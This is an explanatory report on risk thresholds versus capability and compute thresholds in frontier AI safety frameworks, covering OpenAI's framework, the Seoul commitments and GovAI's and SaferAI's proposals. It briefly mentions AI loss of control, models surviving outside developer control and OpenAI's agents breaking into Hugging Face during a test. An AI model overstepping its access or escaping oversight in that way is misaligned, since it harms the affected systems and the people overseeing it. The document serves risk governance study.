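# Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI: Proposals to Limit the Likelihood and Severity of Harm

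## What a risk threshold is and how it differs from a capability threshold

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. Since 2023, a group of risk management researchers has argued that the companies building the most capable AI models should adopt similar limits.

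Those models are usually called frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The harms at issue are extreme, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they identify, assess and limit these risks. The law now covers some of this. OpenAI, for example, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

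A capability threshold is a model ability, defined in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards. It is the most common type of threshold in safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading developers. The dispute is over whether listing dangerous abilities is enough, or whether companies should also state how much risk they accept.

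### Risk and the ways to limit it

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A limit on risk has to fix both, and in its barest form it reads:

P(harm of severity S or worse, within period T) ≤ p

If a developer sets S at 1,000 deaths, T at one year and p at one in 100,000, it promises that the chance of its model causing 1,000 or more deaths in any year will not exceed one in 100,000. (The figures here and in the worked examples below are invented.) SaferAI, a French non-profit, calls this kind of limit a risk tolerance.

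A risk threshold must specify likelihood as well as severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For likelihood, OpenAI relies on judgement, requiring that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Risk managers also use a wider term, risk acceptance criteria, for any conditions under which a risk counts as acceptable. Such a condition could be that the estimated probability is below p, that the model cannot do a certain task, or that it can do the task but certain safeguards are in place. Risk thresholds and capability thresholds are therefore two kinds of risk acceptance criteria, and a company can use both.

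A risk figure can refer to absolute, marginal or residual risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is 4 percent without a certain model and 5 percent once anyone can use it. The absolute risk is the full 5 percent, from all causes, and the marginal risk is the one percentage point that the model adds. If the developer then installs safeguards and the chance falls to 4.2 percent, that is the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The marginal risk is then 0.2 percentage points.

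Marginal risk depends on the baseline against which the developer compares its model. For its lower biological threshold, OpenAI compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Baselines also change when competitors act. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

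### Two rules for the same danger

The two rules below are about cyberattacks. One paraphrases the "High" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework, and the other follows a form suggested by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

- *Capability threshold.* If a model removes the bottlenecks that hold back large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, OpenAI must secure it to a "High" standard. It must also install safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against the model's own misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use.
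- *Risk threshold.* The likelihood of cybercriminals causing X damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

A developer can start applying a capability threshold immediately. OpenAI's testers run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. Each evaluation has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or order deeper study, such as testing by human experts. If the model has crossed it, the group reviews a report on the safeguards, including an assessment of residual risk, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

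Engineers can use all this to decide what to test and roughly what to build. But it doesn't specify how much damage OpenAI expects from a model just past the threshold, how likely that damage is, or why the threshold is set at this capability and not a slightly weaker one. It also gives no figure for how far safeguards must reduce the risk. Two members of the Safety Advisory Group could agree on every test result and still disagree about deployment because they accept different levels of risk.

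The risk rule has the opposite problem. Once someone fills in X and Y, the acceptable level is clear, and anyone can argue about whether it is too high. But no test of the model directly shows whether it meets the rule. The developer needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the model's abilities could lead to the harm. The developer uses it to estimate how much more likely the damage is with the model than without it, then compares the difference with Y. If the difference is too large, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again. The rule does not specify which abilities matter, which safeguards would work, what period the likelihood covers or what the baseline is.

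In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its newest model, Astra, was its first to meet the framework's higher, "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation describes this ability precisely and triggered a demand for stronger safeguards, but a reader cannot work out from it how likely a serious attack has become.

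The framework's text may change. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### How compute stands in for capability, and capability for risk

Some rules use a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a model needs extra scrutiny. Training compute is easy to measure, and developers know it roughly before training starts. It is useful because, so far, models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable.

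Choosing where to set a compute threshold is difficult. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from researchers at Berkeley, compares three options relative to the frontier at the time. Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have new capabilities that are hard to predict. At 10<sup>25</sup>, some models may already have dangerous capabilities. A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> would be the most cautious but might burden developers needlessly.

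The same amount of computation also produces more ability over time, as data, training methods and model designs improve. If a new method needs only a quarter of the operations to reach a given level, a model trained on 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations matches one that would have needed 10<sup>26</sup>, but falls below a limit set at 10<sup>26</sup>. Researchers adjust for this with a measure they call effective compute. The Berkeley paper and the Frontier Model Forum both conclude that compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI similarly planned to repeat its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled.

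Capability is closer to the harm, but it is still only a proxy for risk. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain attack, one in ten of them gets useful help from the model, and one in 1,000 of those who get help succeeds in a given year. The expected number of successful attacks with the model's help is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.1 a year. If the developer then releases the model freely and all 1,000 get useful help, the expected number rises to one a year, even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

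Capability tests bear mainly on the last factor in that sum, and only on part of it. They cannot supply:

- the number of attackers, their skill and their intent;
- who has access to the model, and under what monitoring;
- society's defences, such as how quickly software firms repair flaws or how well health services detect an outbreak.

Developers do write some of these factors into their thresholds. OpenAI's "High" biological threshold concerns help to "novice" actors, people with a basic technical background, so it specifies the attacker's skill but not how many novices want to build a weapon. The company considers access later, when it chooses safeguards, and one argument it accepts for releasing a dangerous model is that only trustworthy people will get it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes judging whether the combined protections suffice for a model's "capabilities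 and access". Developers who use capability thresholds therefore consider these factors case by case, after a model reaches the threshold, and without a stated limit on total risk.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer measures | Operations used in training | What the model can do in tests | Estimated likelihood and severity of harm |
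| Example | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets | Likelihood of X damage rises by no more than Y percentage points |
| Main attraction | Cheap to check, and known early | Testable on the model itself | Refers directly to the harm |
| Main weakness | Misses small but dangerous models and catches large harmless ones | Misses attackers, access and defences | Needs estimates that are hard to make |

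Several participants in a discussion of thresholds at the AI Action Summit in France in early 2025 said it was difficult to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. GovAI's recommendation depends on that translation, because it would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

### The Seoul commitments

The best-known promise about thresholds allows any of these types. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set out "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately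 mitigates them.

Companies must explain how they chose these thresholds and give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. They should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. They may develop and deploy further only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. If mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

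Much of this reads like a description of risk thresholds. A note at the end broadens it, allowing companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. That condition favours capability thresholds, since a test score is easier to check than an estimated probability. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published at Oxford, gives a similarly broad list that adds compute and a system's level of autonomy, and warns that thresholds do not all have to concern the model.

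The note's broad definition of a threshold is hard to reconcile with the commitment on residual risk. If the threshold is a probability, a company can add safeguards until the residual risk is below it. But if the threshold is an ability, such as "can automate a cyberattack", the residual risk cannot be below it, because an ability is not a level of risk. A company can use the ability to decide when to add safeguards, but it still needs another standard for deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The Seoul text does not include one, so a company can comply with its wording by listing abilities and promising adequate mitigation.

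### One name, several meanings

Documents vary in how they use these terms. GovAI notes, for example, that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". The framework grades each danger by "risk level" (low, medium, high or critical), but it defines the levels by what a model can do and gives no probability of harm. Cybersecurity risk is "medium" if the model makes operators more productive by a set factor on key tasks, such as by saving more than half their time.

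In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to score models before and after mitigation and to deploy only those with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below. Calling the second score "residual" risk would be misleading, because OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on the safeguarded model, which mostly measured how much capability a tester could still elicit. Yet OpenAI also counted restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, and that reduces risk without reducing the model's capability. The 2025 version drops "low" and "medium", uses the term "capability thresholds", and makes clear that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

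Governments have used the term "risk threshold" just as loosely. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that companies specify "risk thresholds" in advance and commit to mitigations at each one, which is how capability thresholds usually work. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared "risk thresholds", which, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, included agreeing on when model capabilities could pose severe risks.

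A threshold's label is a poor guide to its type, so it is safer to classify a threshold by what is needed to check it. It is a capability threshold if a tester can check it by giving the model tasks, and a risk threshold if checking it requires an estimate of how often people will come to harm.

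## The researchers behind the proposals, 2023 to 2026

Most advocates of AI risk thresholds work at a few small research groups in Europe and the United States. In 2023 they published separately, and one of them criticized the approach that AI companies had just begun to adopt. By 2026 they were writing long joint papers, two of which list what they do not yet know how to do.

### Three starting points

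In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It used the term "risk tolerance", already familiar to risk managers in other fields, to mean the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. Each organisation was left to choose its own level. Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote a companion guide for general-purpose models, which included some advice on how a developer might define its tolerance.

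The same year, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of GovAI reviewed the techniques that other safety-critical industries use to assess risk and suggested how AI companies could apply them.

The third starting point was a dispute over "responsible scaling policies", which METR proposed in September 2023 that developers adopt. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under such a policy, as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes it, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue until the protections improve. METR described this as a first step and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Anthropic published such a policy the same month.

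### Campos's criticism

On 25 October 2023 Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, answered with a long post, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He had spent about ten months in standards bodies, working with risk managers from fields such as medical devices and cars, and had been reading the safety standards of dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power.

He described risk management as a process that starts with deciding how likely and how severe a harm the project will accept. The organisation then looks systematically for what could go wrong, estimates each risk, reduces any that exceed the limit, keeps monitoring, and reports to the people exposed. Responsible scaling policies omitted the first step and began with the capabilities that a developer should test for.

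Campos questioned an example from METR's own material, which suggested that a model is dangerous if it would let most people with a life sciences degree match specialised PhDs at developing a bioweapon. He asked why the criterion was most people, and whether it would be fine if the model gave that ability to only 10 percent of them. METR could not answer without first stating what risk it was trying to stay below.

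Campos also criticized Anthropic's policy for calling it "unlikely" that a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, could survive on its own outside the company's control. He objected that "unlikely" might mean one in ten or one in 1,000, so if the event happened, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

He also attacked what he called the "white knight clause", which METR offered as an option and Anthropic adopted in a weaker form. It lets a developer that considers itself responsible continue with a dangerous model because less careful rivals would otherwise build one first. Campos thought the clause would make the commitments worthless, since every company considers itself responsible.

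His evidence about the size of the risk was much weaker than his argument about method. He reported that forecasters and safety researchers he had asked put the yearly chance of an ASL-3 model causing human extinction at several percent, and as high as 5 percent. He did not say how many people he had asked or how he chose them, so the figures show little beyond the views of his circle. He proposed a better way to get estimates, in which an independent body would pick a representative panel of forecasters, AI experts and risk managers. The panel would publish its method and estimate risks such as the yearly chance that a given state steals an ASL-3 model.

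One commenter found the post frustrating. Almost everyone agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, the commenter wrote, and the real question was whether writing them into law would make better regulation easier or harder to get later. The commenter expected it to be easier, with many chances to revise the rules. Campos thought there was too little time for that.

Each of them has since proved partly right. The EU and California now have laws on severe risks from AI, but these leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

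### Where the methods come from

The oldest source is nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of two techniques for estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a single mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Engineers estimate a probability for each part and combine the estimates. The researchers' risk models for AI work the same way, but with probabilities for the steps in an attack instead of for pumps and valves.

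The proposals take the order of their steps and much of their vocabulary from standards bodies. Campos compared responsible scaling policies with ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. Later work also uses ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, and the standard for medical devices.

Cybersecurity contributes the FAIR method, which divides an organisation's cyber risk into how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how much each successful attack costs. Arms control contributes the idea that some outcomes, like the use of chemical weapons, should be banned rather than limited. Jackson and colleagues also draw on mainly qualitative writing about AI catastrophe and on Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. They judge that no single tradition is sufficient. The nuclear methods, for instance, assume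 that engineers can list the ways a system fails, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model.

### The groups and the people who connect them

- GovAI followed its 2023 review with a 2024 paper in favour of risk thresholds.
- SaferAI wants developers to state a numerical risk tolerance first and derive the rest from it. It also builds risk models, rates companies' risk management and works on standards.
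- Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote the companion to the NIST framework and, in 2025, recommendations for thresholds of intolerable risk.
- The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares company frameworks with established standards, has proposed tiers of risk, and brings the other groups together.
- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has run an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds.
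- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank in Washington, compared Anthropic's scaling policy in 2024 with the UK government's guidance to companies.

The groups behind the proposals overlap considerably. Henry Papadatos, whom Campos thanked as a colleague in his 2023 post, co-wrote both open-problems papers of 2026. Marta Ziosi of Oxford is the first author of one of them and of a 2025 memo that Campos also worked on. Krystal Jackson worked on thresholds at Berkeley before she moved to the Institute for Security and Technology, and her 2026 paper has co-authors from Berkeley and SaferAI.

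Some of them have worked in the industries they cite. James Gealy, who leads SaferAI's work on standards, spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where he trained satellite operators and worked on launches of supply craft to the International Space Station, according to the OECD's profile *James Gealy*.

### From criticism to joint work in 2025

At the AI Action Summit in early 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened a session on thresholds where the researchers met the people they were criticising. Participants included representatives of nuclear power and aviation, SaferAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum and the EU's AI Office.

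Participants disagreed mainly over whether AI could have numerical limits like those in aviation. Some said that frontier models are too new, change too fast and have too many uses to estimate their risks that way. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. Participants also warned that a probability can hide a value judgement, since someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The OECD's account does not attribute these remarks, so readers cannot tell whether the doubts came from the developers or from the engineers whose methods the researchers want to borrow.

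In October 2025 the Oxford initiative published *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 23 people, three of them from SaferAI. The memo compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It found that the companies often left implicit what they meant by risk, why they had chosen their thresholds, and how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. It recommended that developers justify their criteria and link every threshold to both severity and likelihood.

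The critics had changed their attitude towards the companies since 2023 while making much the same criticism. In 2023 Campos wrote that the core principles of responsible scaling policies were wrong and that companies should abandon them, though he thought many of the details were worth keeping. The memo he co-wrote two years later recommends combining the company frameworks with risk management standards. It also criticises the standards, which are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind, and notes that ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The company frameworks were ahead on some points, such as having outsiders test models, which risk management standards rarely mention.

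### The problems they list as unsolved

Two papers from 2026 set out the researchers' agenda. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and lists the questions still open. Its authors come from universities including Oxford, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and from organisations such as SaferAI, The Future Society and Concordia AI in China. None lists an affiliation with a frontier developer or with GovAI, although the paper cites GovAI's work. Not all of the authors endorse everything in the paper.

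They sort each problem into one of three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or a failure to carry out what people already agree on. Eight of the questions concern risk criteria, the estimation of risk and the decision to accept it:

| Question | Type of problem |
|---|---|
| How can acceptance criteria be tied meaningfully to harms? | Conflict with risk management |
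| How can risk measures stay comparable, and show risk building up across the industry? | Implementation |
| How should a developer trade off competing objectives under high uncertainty? | Conflict with risk management |
| How can risk models cover enough scenarios and the links between them, given little historical data? | Lack of consensus |
| How can test results, usage data, incident reports and studies with people feed into one risk model? | Conflict with risk management |
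| How can an estimate be easy to use and still show its uncertainty? | Conflict with risk management |
| How can developers apply acceptance criteria consistently? | Implementation |
| How should a developer judge the total of several different risks? | Conflict with risk management |

Only one of the eight difficulties is labelled a lack of consensus. This makes them look more like problems of adapting existing practice than of missing knowledge, which suits the researchers' general argument. But the labels are the researchers' own judgement, and some are debatable. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, and that economic damage, deaths and violations of rights may have no common measure. A company could follow every existing standard and still not know how to add up these different harms.

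The second paper, by Jackson and colleagues, covers only risk modelling. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance. Its scope is misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some forms of loss of control. It sorts the open questions into five groups.

- *Structure.* Researchers don't agree on which kind of model suits which risk, and results from different kinds are hard to compare. Most current models also treat the steps of an attack as independent. In reality, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.
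- *Scope.* A risk model covers a few scenarios out of a very large number, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk.
- *Evidence.* Test scores supply only part of what a risk model needs. Experts can fill the gap with estimates, but few know both AI and, say, virology. Some researchers ask language models to play the experts, which means using AI to estimate the risk of AI.
- *Validation.* Flood models can be checked against records of floods. The AI catastrophes have not happened, and the purpose of the models is to help prevent them.
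- *Governance.* It is unsettled who should build the risk models, who should check them, and how much to publish when a detailed scenario could help an attacker.

The scope problem matters most for risk thresholds, because a lower bound can show that a developer has exceeded a limit but not that it is within it. Jackson and colleagues accept this. They say that setting thresholds may need conservative assumptions and upper estimates, while rougher figures are enough for deciding which safeguard to build first. Choosing safeguards is therefore the more realistic use of the estimates for now. Neither paper proposes an acceptable level of risk.

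### Influence and interests

The researchers have most clearly influenced how rules are drafted. Ziosi was a vice-chair among the independent experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, companies should model and estimate systemic risks and set acceptance criteria with a safety margin for error. But they can express an estimate in words such as "moderate", so they can comply without stating a probability. The code also requires "state of the art" methods without defining the phrase. Researchers from Oxford, SaferAI and Berkeley have since written a paper on what it should mean, but it is not yet clear whether regulators will follow it.

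Gealy is co-leading the European standard on AI risk management in the joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, according to the AI Standards Hub's profile *James Gealy*. The standard is meant to support the EU AI Act. His position gives SaferAI a say in the text, but doesn't guarantee that the final version will include a numerical risk tolerance.

Ziosi and colleagues take their definition of general-purpose AI from the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the expert review led by Yoshua Bengio. Stephen Casper, one of Ziosi's co-authors, also co-wrote the first edition, published in 2025.

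The clearest case of researchers influencing a company is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, whose safety framework SaferAI helped to write. Elsewhere, the evidence of influence is mostly resemblance to the researchers' proposals. The Seoul commitments, for example, use the terms "intolerable" and "residual risk", but these are standard risk management terms that governments could have found in many other places. Companies have moved little on the researchers' main demand. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers most often express their acceptance criteria as capability thresholds and often leave out safety margins.

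The researchers also have conflicts of interest. An appeal for SaferAI on Manifund, a site that funds charitable projects, sought a further $300,000, partly to hire machine learning researchers to develop its risk models. Campos was drawing no salary and lived on other grants. SaferAI would gain if regulators demanded the kind of estimates it is raising money to produce. The 2026 workshop paper has a milder conflict. It compares two leading methods for modelling AI risk, one from SaferAI and one from Berkeley, and seven of its eleven authors did the work at one or the other.

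The same paper records a warning from the workshop that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and later audit it. SaferAI rates the risk management of AI developers and has helped one of them write its framework, though it is not a formal auditor.

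## GovAI's proposal: risk thresholds that help set capability thresholds

GovAI wants AI companies to state how much risk they accept, but it doesn't want them to base most of their decisions on risk estimates. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check reliably. They propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

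### Direct and indirect use

A developer uses a risk threshold directly when it estimates the risk of a planned step, such as releasing a model, and compares the estimate with the limit before deciding. It must do this for every major decision, often with whatever evidence it can gather in the weeks before a launch.

Indirect use moves the estimating to an earlier stage:

1. The developer defines the limit on risk.
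2. It builds risk models of the ways its AI could cause the harm.
3. It uses them to find the capability at which the risk would pass the limit.
4. It chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.

Let R(c, s) be the estimated risk from a model with capability c and safeguards s, and let L be the limit. With today's safeguards s₀, the capability threshold is the lowest c at which R(c, s₀) > L. The developer then looks for stronger safeguards s₁ such that R(c, s₁) ≤ L. At some higher capability, the risk will exceed L even with s₁, and that capability becomes the next threshold.

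Once this is done, the people testing a new model only have to check whether it has reached c. They don't need to estimate the probability of a disaster under a deadline, and outsiders can examine the risk model long before a product depends on it.

Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies do three things for now:

1. define risk thresholds, to give their decisions a principled foundation;
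2. use the risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds;
3. rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide.

They also distinguish between a threshold that determines a decision and one that only informs it. If a threshold determines the decision, the company may not release a model that crosses it. If it only informs the decision, the company must consider whether the model crosses it but can also weigh other factors, such as how reliable the risk estimate is. The third recommendation uses risk estimates only to inform decisions, though the authors think the estimates should arguably play a more direct role if they become more reliable.

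### What happens when a developer crosses the limit

Crossing a risk threshold doesn't have to trigger a ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest softer consequences, such as notifying the company's board or a regulator, or running further evaluations. These suit uncertain risk estimates, because a false alarm then leads to some extra work for staff instead of a cancelled product. But they also limit what the threshold can achieve, because a company required to notify its board has complied even if the board then approves the release.

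The authors also describe a scheme with two limits, which several industries use. Above the upper limit the risk is unacceptable, and below the lower one it needs no further reduction. Between them, the developer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, which comes from British safety law, an operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth.

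The middle band suits AI fairly well because a developer can know that its risk falls inside the band without knowing the exact figure. Suppose the upper limit is one in 10,000 a year and the lower limit is one in a million, and a developer can only say that its risk lies between one in 20,000 and one in 500,000. The whole range falls inside the band, so the developer knows what it has to do. This stops working when the range is wider than the band. If the estimate ran from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million, it would span all three zones, and the developer could not tell which one it was in.

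The band also creates extra work for the developer, who has to estimate how much each additional safeguard would reduce the risk, what it would cost, and how it would affect the legitimate users it blocks.

### The case for stating a limit

GovAI's most basic argument is that risk thresholds bring a company's decisions closer to what society cares about. People with no opinion on whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol still have opinions about epidemics, so the public and its representatives can discuss a limit on the likelihood of one. But a company that sets the limit on its own only shows the public how much risk the company accepts. The argument therefore works best for a limit set by a public authority, and GovAI accepts that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to define one.

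Risk thresholds could also help a developer treat different dangers more consistently. Capability thresholds for biology and cyberattacks may look equally strict yet allow very different amounts of expected harm. If the developer derives both from risk limits on the same scale, it can spend its safety budget where it matters most.

Koessler and her co-authors concede that estimates alone could provide this consistency. A developer that has estimated both risks can already see which is larger and which safeguard reduces more harm per dollar. The limit adds a standard for how much reduction is enough.

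For now, the estimates also aren't consistent enough for a safety team to use them to divide its budget. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied GovAI's second step to the dangers that the main developers track. They built an illustrative model of expected harm in dollars for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number. Because AI that automates AI research has no single path to harm, they abandoned expected harm for that danger and proposed a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing.

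A third argument is that a limit makes companies act on their risk estimates, which they could otherwise ignore. GovAI researcher Luca Righetti has since produced an example of such an estimate, summarised in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In December 2025 he estimated how much a certain improvement in AI would add to the danger of bioterrorism. He assumed that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, which he equated to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

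Many people would find that alarming, but it doesn't oblige any developer to do anything, because an estimate can exceed a limit only if someone has set one. The example supports the paper's argument, though how strongly depends on what happens when an estimate exceeds the limit. Notifying a regulator that has the power to intervene is a much stronger consequence than notifying the executives who commissioned the estimate.

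The authors also expect that setting limits in advance will reduce motivated reasoning, where people argue toward the conclusion they want. A company with a finished model, waiting customers and a rival about to launch will be tempted to find the remaining risk tolerable. If it set the limit a year earlier, it can't quietly change what counts as tolerable.

A developer can still adjust the estimate. Models of misuse commonly multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm that each success does. If a team lowers each of the three by a fifth, which would be hard to call unreasonable given the evidence, the result falls by almost half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Using risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds, guards against this better than using them directly, because the developer can build the risk model before it knows which answer will be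 convenient, rather than making the estimate just before launch.

Capability thresholds are also set in advance, so they share part of this advantage. But they lack a stated reason for their position, which makes them easier to move. A company can justify raising a capability threshold that has no link to risk by saying that it now understands the technology better. If the threshold derives from a limit on risk, the company has to show which part of the risk model changed.

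The last argument is that if a company commits years ahead to specific safeguards for each capability threshold, those safeguards may turn out to be useless or needlessly expensive. A risk threshold sets only the acceptable level of risk, so the company can switch to better safeguards when they appear.

This benefit belongs mostly to direct use. A developer that uses risk thresholds indirectly, to set capability thresholds, ends up with a list of capabilities paired with safeguards, much like any other safety framework. It avoids lock-in only if it reruns the risk model whenever safeguards improve. Some existing frameworks also leave the choice of safeguards open, which narrows the contrast with them. OpenAI's, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A numerical limit would remove some of that freedom by defining "sufficiently".

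### The objections

The main objection to risk thresholds is that AI risk estimates are unreliable. The authors agree, which is why they want most decisions to be based on capability thresholds.

That reply only partly succeeds, because using risk thresholds indirectly depends on the same risk estimates. Suppose a developer will accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti's risk model links a rise of 0.85 points in that chance to a rise of 10 points in the share of capable graduates. If risk grows in proportion to the number of capable graduates, the capability threshold would be a rise of about 1.2 points in that share. If the risk model is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the right threshold could be anywhere from 0.12 to 12 points, or from one extra graduate in 800 to one in eight. Later testing would not reveal the mistake,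 because it would accurately measure whether the AI model had reached the threshold but not whether the threshold was right.

Testing a threshold like this would be hard in any case. A controlled trial would need more than a thousand participants attempting difficult laboratory work to detect a rise of 1.2 points. The developer would probably have to use a cheaper substitute, such as a written test, and make a further assumption about how scores relate to laboratory success.

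Using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds still has two advantages when risk estimates are poor. Other people can correct errors in a published risk model, which they can't do when a developer chooses a capability threshold by intuition. A developer can also add a safety margin by setting the threshold at the cautious end of the range, which is 0.12 points in this example. The developer might then find that some existing models already exceed the threshold, which would be unwelcome but useful to know.

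Another worry is that a limit rewards low risk estimates. A company that must stop if its estimate reaches one in 10,000 has a strong reason to arrive at one in 11,000. Companies can also get around capability thresholds by running undemanding tests, but outsiders can repeat a test more easily than a chain of judgements about terrorists. Softer consequences for exceeding the limit would reduce the temptation, but would also make the limit less useful.

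Choosing a number is also difficult because someone has to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable in return for a new model's benefits, and a company that publishes its answer can expect hostile headlines. That doesn't justify avoiding a limit, since any developer that releases a model with some chance of, for example, contributing to an epidemic has accepted that chance whether or not it has written it down. But the prospect of bad publicity gives companies a strong reason to keep the number private, and any proposal that relies on voluntary publication has to overcome it.

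The remaining objection is about who sets the thresholds. The people who would suffer from an attack are mostly not the developer's customers or shareholders, and they have no vote on its safety committee. GovAI proposes that regulators start exploring the subject now, while companies define thresholds for their own use. Experts seem to want more groups involved. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which Schuett led with the OECD in 2024 and which drew 166 expert responses, participants generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds together.

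### Choosing the acceptable level

Koessler et al. discuss three ways to set a risk threshold: looking at the risks people already accept, copying the limits used in other industries, and weighing costs against benefits.

Economists call the first method revealed preference. An analyst infers what risks people accept from what they do, rather than asking them. For example, people drive cars, so they apparently accept the yearly chance of dying on the road. The engineer Chauncey Starr used this approach in 1969 and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than risks that others impose on them.

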